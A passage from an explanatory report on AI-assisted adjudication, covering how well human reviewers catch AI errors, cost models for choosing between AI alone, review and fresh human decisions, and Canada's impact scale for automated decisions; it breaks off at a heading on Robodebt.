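The broadest evidence comes from Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone, by a fairly small gap of about 0.23 standard deviations. Combinations did better at creating content than at making decisions. They tended to beat both partners when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

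In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, a more recent overview by researchers, reaches a similar conclusion. It reports that people struggle to tell accurate outputs from inaccurate ones, especially as AI improves, and that human involvement tends to make AI-based decisions less accurate. It also says that adding a person makes the public more willing to accept AI, even if that person improves nothing.

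An average over many tasks may not hold in a particular court, and few of these experiments resemble the work of a judge with a long file and a complete draft. The difference between deciding and creating content is still useful, because adjudicators do both. It suggests that AI may help more with writing up a decision the judge has already made than with making the decision. Targeted training also moved Pakistan's judges in that direction.

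### Rulings that US judges withdrew

Two US federal judges withdrew or replaced rulings in 2025 because of AI errors. Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey withdrew a decision in a securities case that contained invented quotes and misdescribed precedents. Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi replaced an order that contained AI-invented facts. In letters to the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, they explained that an intern had used ChatGPT in one case and a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, in the other. Both chambers issued the drafts before finishing their usual checks.

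Lawyers in the cases spotted the errors, which suggests that the parties are an important safeguard. But the lawyers caught them partly because quotes and names are easy to check. A party without a lawyer might have missed even those errors.

Many more rulings may carry the same risk. In a 2026 survey by researchers at Northwestern University, more than 60% of the federal judges who replied said they used at least one AI tool in their work, and roughly a fifth used one every week or every day. Only about a hundred judges replied, and those interested in AI may have been more likely to reply. The figures may also include judges who use AI only to search for cases and don't sign drafts it wrote.

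Neither the withdrawn rulings nor the survey gives an error rate. Two known failures could mean that judges catch almost every mistake or that they miss most of them. Checking a random sample of rulings would help show which, as with refused insurance claims.

### What improves checking?

The most promising change is to make the reviewer decide before she sees the draft. In the bathroom dispute, she could write "$3,500, because he finished the job but sealed the shower badly" rather than a full judgment. If the draft then awards $6,000, she has to explain the difference, at least to herself. EDPS reports that some radiologists already work this way and that it can reduce automation bias. The evidence in law is limited. The judge also still has to read the file, so under this approach the AI draft mainly saves her writing time.

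Replacing the AI's answer with a list of evidence may not improve people's decisions. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) tested a system that gave people evidence instead of a recommendation. People who used it did no better than people without AI, and took longer than people who saw only recommendations. A weak AI could explain part of this, since 44% of the people working alone outperformed it.

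Links from each claim to its source should make misquotes and unsupported facts easier to catch. In an earlier study that Nielsen and colleagues describe, two legally trained employees took 148 seconds on average to check an AI summary of a complaint, but only 83 seconds when the software highlighted the words that had most influenced the summary. This gives only limited support, because two people are too few to rely on and faster checking may not catch more errors. The employees also said that the highlighting made them trust the summaries more, which is helpful only if the summaries are reliable. Links do not show what a draft leaves out, so the reviewer also needs a list of every document that the draft does not cite.

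Reviewers need enough time to open those documents. EDPS cites aviation research that found time pressure can worsen automation bias. A forum can measure how long people take to decide similar cases from the file, and treat reviews that take a small fraction of that time as a warning sign. A minimum time alone would not help much, because a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it.

Authority to override the AI helps only if reviewers can use it without harming their career or pay. EDPS describes experiments in which 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending were no more likely to follow an AI designed to reduce bias than one that was not. They tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness. Infobae's *Los empleados no están cuestionando lo suficiente los consejos de la IA* (2026) reports a similar problem in an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School. People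 acting as loan officers often chose not to see why an AI had rated an applicant as risky, although the reasons could have revealed racial or gender bias. They did this more often when their bonus depended on repayment.

Better incentives can partly help. When Marcoccia and colleagues rewarded right answers and penalised wrong ones, people followed the bad advice less and said "I don't know" more, but they still said it far less often than people without AI. An insurer could pay claims staff for decisions that pass an independent check, rather than for the number of claims they close.

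Training should include examples of the AI getting things wrong. EDPS cites research in which people who experienced failures during training showed less automation bias later. The Pakistan trial is good evidence that practical training changes what judges use AI for, but it did not test whether they became better at catching mistakes.

### Testing reviewers with seeded cases

Motivating reviewers gets harder as the AI improves. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research in which Bastani and Cachon found that companies may have to spend more to get people to oversee a more reliable AI. If one draft in 50 is wrong and a reviewer reads five a day, she sees a mistake about once every two weeks. A colleague who approves everything without reading it will agree with her on nearly all drafts, so their manager may not be able to tell which of them reads the drafts.

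Airport security has a partial solution. Software inserts images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans at unpredictable times and immediately tells the screener whether she caught them. EDPS suggests similar tests for people who oversee automated decisions. A forum could do this with seeded cases, which are test cases with a known error:

1. Choose closed cases on which several experienced adjudicators agree about the right answer.
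2. Collect drafts in which the AI really got these cases wrong, or add realistic mistakes, such as a missing argument or a misread clause.
3. Mix them with sound drafts of other closed cases, and place both among the reviewers' ordinary work.
4. Stop the test decisions before they reach any real party.
5. Count how many errors the reviewers correct and how many sound drafts they make wrong, then show them what they missed.

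If reviewers correct 30 of 60 seeded errors, their measured detection rate is 50%. The margin of error is about 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 60), or 13 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 37% to 63%. This sample is large enough to show that reviewers miss many errors, but too small to compare types of error. If 20 of the 60 were omissions, the margin for omissions alone would be about 22 points. The forum would need about 385 seeded errors to reduce the margin to 5 points.

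How reviewers handle correct drafts matters just as much, because they can add more mistakes than they fix. If the AI gets 5% of cases wrong and reviewers catch half of those mistakes, review helps only if reviewers introduce errors into fewer than about 2.6% of the correct drafts. Sixty correct drafts are too few to show whether reviewers meet that threshold, because 3 bad changes out of 60 would be consistent with a true rate from about 1% to 14%. With 4 bad changes out of 400, the forum could be fairly confident that review helps.

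The forum can use the same cases to compare ways of reviewing, for example by having a random half of its reviewers decide before they see the draft. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) describes a similar experiment in which students judged eight AI writing suggestions. One randomly chosen group had to justify each choice in writing, while another only had to accept or reject each suggestion.

Seeded cases can overstate how well reviewers catch errors. If 10% of drafts contain planted errors but the AI normally gets only 2% wrong, reviewers see mistakes more often than usual and may stay more alert. They may also learn to recognise test cases from old dates or familiar names. Running the tests permanently, at a low and irregular rate, would reduce both problems.

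A seeded test also covers only mistakes that somebody has already noticed. If nobody knows that the AI misreads a common guarantee clause, the test won't include that error. The forum therefore also needs people to decide a random sample of real cases from scratch and compare their decisions with the reviewed drafts.

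## How should automation be limited as stakes rise?

Error rates count every mistake equally, so a forum deciding how much to automate also has to consider what each mistake costs. A customer who wrongly loses a card dispute may be out $180, while a patient whose insurer wrongly refuses a claim may lose her savings.

For any class of disputes, the forum can let AI decide alone, have a person review the AI's output, or have a person decide the case afresh from the file. Review costs more than AI alone, and a fresh decision costs even more. Whether the extra money is worth spending depends on how many mistakes it prevents and how much harm each one would do.

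### When does review pay for itself?

Let L be the loss from a wrong decision and c the cost of reviewing one case. As before, p is the AI's error rate, d the reviewer's detection rate and f her false-override rate. Review removes pd errors per case on average and adds (1 − p)f, so it pays when:

L[pd − (1 − p)f] > c

A fresh decision costs C and is wrong with probability h. It beats review when the errors it would still prevent are worth more than the extra cost:

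L{p − [pd − (1 − p)f] − h} > C − c

In a hypothetical example, the AI is wrong in 8% of cases. A reviewer corrects half of those errors, introduces errors into 1% of the correct outputs, and costs $60 per case. A fresh decision is wrong 4% of the time and costs $900.

Review then prevents a net 3.08 errors per 100 cases (0.08 × 0.5 − 0.92 × 0.01 = 0.0308) and leaves 4.92. It is worth its $60 cost per case when L is above about $1,950 (60 / 0.0308). A fresh decision prevents another 0.92 errors per 100 cases for an extra $840 per case, so it is worth the extra cost when L is above about $91,300 (840 / 0.0092). The table's totals include the average loss from errors and the cost of people's time, but not the small cost of running the AI.

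| Who decides | Errors per 1,000 cases | Total cost per case, L = $1,000 | L = $10,000 | L = $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 80 | **$80** | $800 | $16,000 |
| AI, then review | 49 | $109 | **$552** | $9,900 |
| Fresh decision | 40 | $940 | $1,300 | **$8,900** |

The bathroom dispute, with $6,000 at stake, falls in the range for review. That range is wide because having this reviewer check a decision works almost as well as deciding the case afresh and costs a fifteenth as much.

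### What if reviewers miss most of the errors?

The evidence on judges, officials and AI-written drafts gives little reason to assume that reviewers catch half of all errors. With everything else unchanged, lower detection rates shrink the range for review and then eliminate it:

| Errors the reviewer corrects (d) | AI alone is cheapest | Review is cheapest | A fresh decision is cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|
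| 50% | Below $1,950 | $1,950 to $91,300 | Above $91,300 |
| 30% | Below $4,050 | $4,050 to $33,300 | Above $33,300 |
| 15% | Below $21,400 | $21,400 to $22,600 | Above $22,600 |
| 10% | Below $22,500 | Never | Above $22,500 |

A reviewer who catches 10% of the errors corrects 8 in every 1,000 cases and adds about 9, so review does harm whatever the stakes. With these numbers, a reviewer has to catch at least 11.5% of the errors to correct as many as they add.

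Poor review raises the limit for letting the AI decide alone from $1,950 to more than $21,000. The AI is still wrong 8% of the time, and the limit rises only because the review is worse. In a $20,000 dispute, a review that caught half the errors would save $616 on average, so the forum could spend $600 on it, ten times the original $60, and still save money. Usually the forum should try to fix the review before it lets the AI decide such disputes alone.

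A nominal reviewer can also lead a forum to use AI in cases that need a fresh decision. Suppose a forum uses AI drafts with review in $50,000 disputes because it believes its reviewers catch half the errors. It expects a total cost of $2,520 per case, $380 less than a fresh decision. If the reviewers actually catch only 10%, the total is $4,120, or $1,220 more than a fresh decision. The forum's accounts will not show this extra cost, so it will still think it is saving money.

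Higher stakes therefore justify better review as well as more of it. If a $200 review catches 60% of errors and a $60 review catches 50%, the extra $140 pays for itself when more than $17,500 is at stake. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) shows that detection can depend strongly on effort. An AI reviewer checking AI drafts with planted errors caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. Human reviewers may not follow the same pattern, but a forum should treat the detection rate d as something it can raise by paying for better review.

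A simulation of US food-assistance payments, *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), suggests that how well reviewers correct errors can matter as much as how well the AI finds them. When people checked only the cases that AI flagged, 17 jurisdictions reached the target for payment errors if reviewers corrected 60% of the real errors they were shown, and 21 if they corrected all of them. Raising the share of detectable errors that the AI flagged from 60% to 100% also increased the number of jurisdictions from 17 to 21.

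### When the AI makes fewer mistakes than people

This rule does not always assign high-stakes disputes to people. Suppose the AI is wrong 1.5% of the time and a person's fresh decision is still wrong 4% of the time. The fresh decision costs more and is wrong more often, so it is the worse choice at any stakes. In a $1 million dispute, it would add $25,000 to the average loss, on top of its $900 cost.

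Review does not help here either, because the reviewer in the first example would add more mistakes than she corrected. With that reviewer, using AI alone is cheapest at any stakes once the AI's error rate falls below about 2%, and its cost advantage grows as the stakes rise.

Still having a person decide the largest disputes requires a reason other than average accuracy. A later section covers several such reasons. High stakes are not enough by themselves, because they also make human errors more harmful.

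### Setting a cut-off for each case

The calculation so far uses one average error rate for a whole class of disputes. If the AI can estimate how likely it is to be right in each case, the forum can route cases individually instead. The mathematics comes from research on character recognition, where C. K. Chow worked out when a machine should leave an item unclassified for other handling.

Chow's rule sets the penalty for a wrong answer at 1 and the penalty for a refusal at some fraction of that, r. The machine answers only if its probability of being right is above 1 − r. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains that when there are two possible answers, the machine refuses whenever the probability of "yes" is between r and 1 − r. If the penalty for a refusal is a fifth of the penalty for an error, the machine refuses when that probability is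 between 20% and 80%.

In a dispute, r is the cost of a person's decision divided by the loss from a mistake, so the cut-off rises with the stakes. If a person's decision costs $900, the AI would need to be 85% sure in a $6,000 dispute and 99% sure in a $90,000 one. This assumes that the person is always right.

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, drops that assumption in a theoretical paper about software that reads invoices and bank statements. If people are still wrong with probability h, a case should go to a person when the AI's probability of being right is below:

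1 − h − C/L

With a human error rate (h) of 4%, the confidence cut-off is 81% in the $6,000 dispute and 95% in the $90,000 one. It never exceeds 96%, however much is at stake, because sending a case to someone who is wrong 4% of the time cannot help when the AI is more than 96% sure. Lonkar's formula fits cases people decide from scratch better than reviews of AI drafts, because reviewers who start from the AI's answer tend to leave more errors when the AI makes more.

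These rules need accurate probabilities, which forums rarely have. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), earlier research found that Chow's rule performs badly when the probabilities are badly wrong. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, tested four AI models on six document tasks from financial services. To keep errors within 1%, people had to check everything when the AI gave no confidence scores, but only about half when it had to cite its sources and state its confidence. But on summaries of real fund documents, the scores barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This was a small study by one independent researcher, and most of the documents were synthetic.

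### Who would do better on this case?

A low confidence score is also a poor reason to refer a case to a person who would find it just as hard. Suppose the AI is right in 70% of disputes over a smudged date, and people are right in 72%. In disputes over a witness's honesty, the AI is right in 85% and people in 97%. Referring 100 date disputes to people prevents two errors, while referring 100 honesty disputes prevents twelve, even though the AI is more reliable in the honesty disputes.

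Research on "learning to defer" tries to account for this. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) credits the idea to Madras and colleagues, who in 2018 trained a system to choose the decider, human or AI, that it predicted would do better. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, developed a method that learns one function to predict the answer and another to decide who should give it. They point out that the expert may have information the model lacks, as a judge does after watching the builder answer questions, and that this makes it hard to determine when the model should defer.

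To learn whether the person or the AI is better at each kind of case, the forum needs to have both decide a sample of the same cases and then establish who was right. Comparing their answers alone is not enough. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proves that, in general, the forum has to study how the two perform together, even if both give well-calibrated probabilities.

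A forum could also refer only part of a case to a human. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) divided the assessment of scientific papers into ten questions, such as how original a paper was. An LLM answered all ten. Adding human answers to the best three questions gave about as accurate a prediction of the paper's overall score as adding them to all ten.

The method picks questions that affect the result and on which people's answers vary in ways the AI's answers don't follow. The size of the disagreement doesn't determine which questions it picks. If an AI always estimates repair costs 20% too high, software can subtract the excess without anyone checking each estimate. In the bathroom dispute, a judge might spend her time on what caused the leak and leave the dates and sums to software.

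The evidence is still indirect. Another LLM extracted the human answers from old reviews, which probably makes the results look better than they should, and nobody has tested the method on legal disputes. A judge who rules on three questions also has to trust the AI on the rest.

### Legal procedure already weighs these costs

Richard Posner's *An Economic Approach to Legal Procedure and Judicial Administration* (1973) applied similar reasoning to courts. (He is not the Posner who tested GPT-4o on the war-crimes appeal.) The paper argued that procedure should minimise the sum of error costs and direct costs, such as the time of judges and lawyers, so spending a dollar to prevent 99 cents of error costs is a waste.

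Posner gave the example of a person facing deportation or the loss of a licence who wants a full hearing. The hearing is worth more if the disputed facts are the kind that hearings establish well, and if a mistake would hurt her badly. He admitted that estimates of these costs would rarely be better than crude approximations.

He also noticed that people spend more on a case when more is at stake, which makes a wrong result less likely. The invented example leaves this out. In a $200,000 building dispute, two sets of lawyers will probably check every citation in an AI draft, while in a $500 dispute perhaps nobody will. An uncorrected error may therefore be less likely in large disputes, and total error costs could even be higher in a class of small ones. A forum should measure p and d separately for small and large cases.

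The US Supreme Court adopted a similar balance three years later. George Eldridge's disability benefits stopped in 1972 after officials reviewed his medical file and his written answers. He would get back pay if he won later, but he argued that the Constitution entitled him to a hearing before the payments stopped. Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, wrote for the majority that courts should consider three factors, which correspond closely to the terms of the formula:

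| Factor in *Mathews* | Closest term in the formula |
|---|---|
| The private interest at stake | L |
| The risk of a wrong decision, and the probable value "if any" of further safeguards | p, and the net share of errors that review prevents |
| The government's interest, including the cost of further safeguards | c or C |

The words "if any" leave room for a safeguard that prevents no errors, such as a reviewer who approves everything.

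Eldridge lost. Powell reasoned that disability decisions mostly depend on doctors' reports, which a hearing does little to improve. He also reasoned that disabled workers usually need each payment less desperately than people on welfare, who had won a right to prior hearings in 1970. He added that the cost of extra hearings might "come out of the pockets of the deserving", because money for benefits is limited.

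The parties disagreed about how often the agency was wrong. Claimants had won 58.6% of appeals of reconsidered decisions, but the overall reversal rate was 3.3%. Powell treated these figures as relevant but not decisive, partly because people could submit new evidence on appeal.

The case also shows that a rule can be sensible for a class of cases and still fail someone in that class. Powell wrote that procedure should reflect the risk of error in "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions." But a final decision after a hearing took more than a year, and Justice Brennan, dissenting, pointed to indications that because Eldridge lost his benefits, his home was foreclosed on and his furniture was repossessed, leaving him, his wife and their children to sleep in one bed. Back pay would not undo those harms. Similarly, a forum that sets L at the average loss for a class will give too little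 protection to people who stand to lose much more.

In *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication*, Mashaw argues more broadly that the Court concentrated on technique and neglected the values that a right to due process might protect. The cost formula has the same weakness. If being heard matters to Eldridge apart from its effect on the result, the formula leaves that out unless somebody puts a price on it.

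Old answers may also need revising as technology changes. *Adaptable Due Process* points out that US welfare agencies can now cut off benefits through automated decisions that recipients find hard to challenge, while funding for recipients' lawyers has fallen. Both changes weaken the protection of a hearing held after the cutoff, which strengthens the case for taking more care before it.

### Which cases should busy reviewers see?

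The formula assumes that a forum can buy as much review as it wants at $60 a case. But a forum may have a fixed number of reviewers, so each case they check makes others wait. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) adds a congestion cost to the direct cost of human work, and this added cost rises faster as the queue grows. If congestion raises the real cost of a review from $60 to $120, AI alone becomes the cheapest choice for disputes up to about $3,900.

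Suppose a forum gets 1,000 disputes a day and its staff can review 300. If its routing rule sends them 350, the queue grows by 50 every day. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) proposes automatically tolerating more errors when this happens, so that fewer cases go to people. That clears the queue, but people's protection then depends on how many staff the forum hired. Lonkar's approach is safer because it limits both the error rate and the amount of review. If no cut-off satisfies both limits, the AI does not qualify to decide alone, and the forum has to hire more reviewers, improve the AI or automate less.

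Two AI systems with almost the same accuracy can need very different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other needed 29.6%. At those rates, 1,000 disputes a day would require 392 reviews with the first system and 296 with the second, so a staff that can review 300 a day could keep up only with the second.

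*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that when time is short, reviewers should prioritize cases by how likely the AI is to be wrong, whether a reviewer can fix the error, how much harm it would do, and how long the check takes. A simple way to rank cases is to divide the net saving from a review, L[pd − (1 − p)f], by the minutes the review takes.

Of two $5,000 disputes, the one the AI is more likely to get wrong may benefit less from human review. In one such pair, the AI has a 20% chance of being wrong about the first dispute, probably because a document is missing, and a 30-minute review would find the mistake 10% of the time. It has an 8% chance of being wrong about the second, probably because it misread a date, and a 10-minute review would find the mistake 60% of the time. If the reviewer wrongly changes 1% of correct outputs in both, review is worth $2 per minute in the first dispute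 and about $19 in the second. The first may need something other than review, such as a request to the parties for the missing document.

### When one kind of mistake is worse

Using a single L also means treating the two possible mistakes as equally harmful. That is often roughly right in a dispute between a builder and a customer, since one wrongly loses what the other wrongly gains, but much less so when an insurer refuses to cover treatment.

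Suppose a wrong refusal does the patient $20,000 of harm, and a wrong approval costs the insurer $2,000. To minimise the average loss, an AI should refuse a claim only if it is at least 91% sure that the plan does not cover it (20,000 / 22,000).

The difference affects review even more. With the same 8% error rate and the same reviewer, checking a refusal saves about $782 on average, because the reviewer mostly prevents expensive mistakes and occasionally makes a cheap one. Checking an approval loses about $104 on average, before the $60 for her time, because most of the mistakes she prevents are cheap and she occasionally refuses someone who should have been treated.

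So the insurer should have people check refusals and let approvals take effect automatically. California's and Arizona's laws likewise require a clinician only for refusals.

Forums will often not know these costs precisely. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) suggests limiting the share of cases that the machine declines to decide, which avoids having to estimate them. But any such limits still involve a judgement, though a less visible one, about which mistakes matter more.

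### Can appeals do the work of review?

Parties often know when a decision is wrong. Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, argues that appeals use this knowledge and cost relatively little because the higher tribunal hears only some cases.

Let a be the share of wrong AI decisions that people appeal and b the share of right ones. If each appeal gets a fresh decision with error rate h, the final error rate is:

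p(1 − a) + h[pa + (1 − p)b]

Suppose people appeal 60% of the AI's wrong decisions and 5% of its right ones. With the original numbers, the final error rate is 3.6%, at a cost of about $85 per case. That error rate is lower than the 4.9% from reviewing every case, and slightly lower than the 4% from making a fresh decision in every case, which costs $900 per case. Appeals work so well here because they concentrate human effort on the cases most likely to be wrong.

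If people appeal only 9% of the wrong decisions, the final error rate is 7.5%, so appeals cannot replace review. Californian debtors respond to claims at about that 9% rate. The forum also has to consider whether an appeal can repair the damage, which it could not have done for the Eldridge family.

A cheap preliminary review can cut the cost further. In another paper, Shavell recommends letting the losing party choose between a full appeal and asking the higher court whether it will take the case. Many appellants would choose to ask first, because this is cheaper and would spare them the expense of a full hearing if their case looked unpromising. An AI could help them choose, though it should not be the same AI that made the decision under appeal.

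### What if nobody knows the error rate?

These limits all depend on p, the AI's error rate, which a forum has to estimate from a test. If the AI gets 16 of 200 cases wrong, the best estimate is 8%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 12%. At 12%, the limit for AI alone falls from $1,950 to about $1,170, and the amount above which a fresh decision is better than review falls from $91,300 to about $29,200.

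Minimising the average loss doesn't require using the higher figure. If the AI's error rate is equally likely to be 4% or 12%, the average loss is the same as with a known rate of 8%. Other considerations justify starting with lower limits.

Tests are usually easier than real work, so the estimate is more likely to be too low than too high. Ahuja's synthetic documents, for example, were cleaner than the ones a real firm receives. A shared error could also cause thousands of losses at once, which a forum may be unable to repay. A forum that gives too many cases to people can still discover that the AI would have decided them well, but it may never discover the AI's mistakes if it gives too many to the AI.

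Showing that an AI rarely makes errors takes a very large test. Lonkar calculates that an AI would have to decide about 2,995 independent cases without an error to show with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 1 in 1,000. Fifty claims on the same contract form provide much less evidence than fifty unrelated ones.

### Raising a limit on evidence

A forum can start with a low limit on the disputes AI decides alone and raise that limit as it learns more. Suppose AI alone decides disputes up to $1,000, and people decide larger ones from the file. The AI can also decide the larger disputes without showing anyone its answers. The forum then has both a human and an AI decision for each of these disputes, at little extra cost.

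When the AI and a human adjudicator disagree, the human will sometimes be the one who is mistaken, so another adjudicator should settle the disagreement without knowing which answer came from the AI. That adjudicator should also check a sample of the cases where the two agreed.

Rearranging the first formula gives the standard that the AI has to meet. It is cheaper than AI with review when:

p < (c/L + f) / (d + f)

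| Proposed limit for AI alone | Error rate must be below |
|---|---|
| $1,000 | 13.7% |
| $1,950 | 8.0% |
| $3,000 | 5.9% |
| $6,000 | 3.9% |
| $50,000 | 2.2% |

To raise the limit to $3,000, the forum needs good evidence that the AI's error rate is below 5.9% in disputes between $1,000 and $3,000. Results from smaller disputes are not enough, because larger ones may have longer files and harder questions. If the AI gets 24 of 600 cases in this range wrong, its measured error rate is 4% and its true rate is probably below 5.6%, which is low enough. A measured rate of 4% from only 400 cases would not be sufficient evidence, because the true rate could plausibly be about 6%. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) studies the more general question of how many expert evaluations an organisation needs before it can safely automate more.

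The forum should set the standard before it sees the results. Otherwise, it may keep adjusting the limit or the confidence cut-off until the AI passes. Lonkar recommends choosing the cut-off using one set of cases, testing it once on another, and not relaxing it after seeing the errors. Ahuja found that 3 of the 20 setups with citations and confidence scores exceeded the permitted error rate even though the cut-off was set and tested on separate cases.

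The table also assumes that reviewers catch half the errors. If they caught only 15%, the formula would allow AI to decide $3,000 disputes alone with an error rate of almost 19%, because review would achieve so little. To keep bad review from loosening the standard, the forum should calculate the error limit using the detection rate a competent reviewer could achieve, then check that a fresh decision would not be cheaper still.

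Once the limit goes up, the forum needs the same random checks as with routing, and larger samples will expose problems sooner. Suppose AI decides 1,000 disputes a month and its error rate rises from 4% to 8% after a software update. If people recheck 50 decisions a month, they should expect to find four errors instead of two, which could easily be chance. They might need about half a year to be sure, and by then the AI would have made about 240 extra errors, worth up to $720,000 at the $3,000 limit. If they rechecked 200 a month, they would find the problem in a month or two. The forum could also return to the old limit whenever its supplier changes the model, until the new version passes the same test.

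## What should count as the stakes?

The cost model requires a figure for the loss from a wrong decision. The sum in dispute is the easiest to use because it is on the claim form and both parties already know it. But a mistake can do far more harm in one dispute than in another over the same sum.

### What the sum leaves out

The same loss hurts a poor person more than a rich one. Economists often model this by assuming that welfare rises with the logarithm of wealth. On that assumption, losing $6,000 does about 150 times as much harm to a builder with $10,000 as to one with $1 million (ln 0.4 is −0.916 and ln 0.994 is −0.006). The ratio depends heavily on the assumption. Few forums would want to demand bank statements from everyone who files a claim, but they could ask whether losing would leave a party unable to pay next month's rent, and send the case to a person if so. Some people would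 exaggerate to get a human adjudicator, which would cost the forum money but usually wouldn't harm the other side much.

A mistake also does less harm if somebody can undo it. If a bank wrongly rejects a customer's dispute over $180 shoes, it can refund her later with interest. If it wrongly rejects a $1,200 dispute and she loses her flat because she can't pay the rent, a later refund won't get the flat back.

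Some of the worst losses from a dispute don't appear in the claim. A landlord's claim for $900 in unpaid rent may end in eviction, and a mistaken finding of fraud may cost someone a job. In England and Wales, a county court judgment that the loser does not pay within a month normally stays on a public register for six years, where lenders can see it. The amount claimed doesn't show how serious these effects could be, so a forum needs a separate rule for cases that could affect someone's liberty, home or reputation.

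A small case can also settle the law for many others. In 2015, the UK Supreme Court ruled on an £85 parking charge in *ParkingEye v Beavis*, and its judgment now governs penalty clauses in contracts worth millions. Most small disputes set no precedent, but an AI adjudicator can have a similar effect without anyone intending it. If it interprets a standard guarantee clause in the builder's favour once, it will probably do so in the next thousand cases, even though nobody has argued the point before a judge.

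The stakes therefore include the number of cases that one fault can affect, which a case-by-case measure leaves out.

### Canada's four levels

Canada's federal government has the clearest working scale for rating stakes. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in 2019 and applies to departments, a group of about 97 federal institutions, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. It covers software that decides alone and software that only gives an official a score or a summary. Before launching a system, a department has to complete a questionnaire, publish the results and follow the rules for the system's impact level, which is one of four.

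The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* sets out the scoring. It has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 75. A department that gets at least 80% of the safeguard points deducts 15% from its risk score. The level depends on the risk score, after any deduction, as a percentage of 169.

Several questions in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) match the dimensions of stakes above. Officials assess how reversible a decision's effects are, how long they could last, and how much they could affect people's rights, dignity, health and economic interests.

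| Level | Risk score | Typical effects | Who may decide | Outside experts who must review the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, brief and reversible | Software alone | None |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | Software alone | At least one |
| III | 51–75% | High, lasting and hard to reverse | A person makes the final decision | At least one |
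| IV | 76–100% | Very high, permanent | A person makes the final decision | At least two |

A Level III system also needs approval from the department's top official, and a Level IV system needs it from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lets software decide alone at Levels I and II but not at III and IV. This main division was already in the 2023 version, and the latest amendments kept it. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the government made those amendments on June 24, 2025, to improve transparency, senior officials' accountability, testing and monitoring.

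The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft of the amendments, described people's role in more detail. At the two lower levels, people would take part in quality assurance and be able to override the system. At the two higher levels, they would also review its decisions or recommendations "for accuracy and appropriateness". An official could meet this duty without making a fresh decision. Neither the draft nor the 2023 version required departments to measure how many errors their reviewers catch.

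### Scoring an example

Suppose a department wants software to decide whether people must repay a housing benefit, and its answers produce these invented scores:

| Risk area | Points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 12 | 22 |
| System | 8 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 7 | 15 |
| Type of decision | 8 | 8 |
| Impact on people | 34 | 52 |
| Data | 26 | 55 |
| Total | 95 | 169 |

The total is 56% of the maximum, so the system is at Level III and a person has to make each final decision. If the department scores 60 out of 75 for safeguards, which is exactly 80%, the deduction lowers the total from 95 points to about 81, or 48%. That puts the system at Level II, where the software may decide alone. With a safeguards score of 59, it would stay at Level III.

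Some deduction is reasonable, because safeguards such as audit trails and a good appeals process make mistakes easier to find and correct. But the department also earns safeguard points for consulting people and protecting privacy, which does little to help a tenant the software wrongly orders to repay $3,000.

The weights are also odd for a scale of stakes. Questions about data are worth slightly more than questions about the impact on people. A system with the maximum score for impact and for type of decision would have 60 points, or 36%, and would need at least 26 more from the other areas to reach Level III. Such a system would probably score points elsewhere too, for example because it uses personal data.

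Uncertainty also lowers the score, because the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. A department that has never studied how long the harm from its mistakes lasts can therefore get a lower score than one that has found the harm lasts for years. Telling departments to choose the highest-scoring option instead would give them a reason to find out.

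The questionnaire also largely misses how many people the same error could affect. Officials enter the proportion of clients that the system will handle, but none of the risk questions in the spring 2025 wording covers the number of clients. Officials would therefore give a higher answer for software that handles all 200 users of a small programme than for software that handles one million of a programme's five million users. The Secretariat does suggest reviewing an assessment more often if the system affects many people.

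### How one department applied the scale

A department also scores its own system, so it has some reason to describe the effects as mild. *Is This Not Enough?* (2026) examines how Canada's immigration department assessed software that sorts temporary visa applications but leaves every refusal to an officer. The system scored Level II. The department rated its effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", and justified this partly by pointing out that the software only sorts applications and automates only positive findings.

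That argument is fair for the software's direct effects, because the software can't refuse anybody. But its sorting can affect which applicants get close scrutiny, and someone wrongly refused a visa could miss a parent's funeral. The study calls the two ratings a mismatch. It covers one system and relies on official documents, so it doesn't show that departments generally score themselves too low.

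The Government of Canada guide excludes from the scale systems that only automate calculations or apply straightforward criteria set by law, as well as everything used by the Canada Revenue Agency, the national tax authority. Adding up a bill doesn't need an impact assessment, but one simple calculation in Australia produced hundreds of thousands of unlawful debts.

### Robodebt

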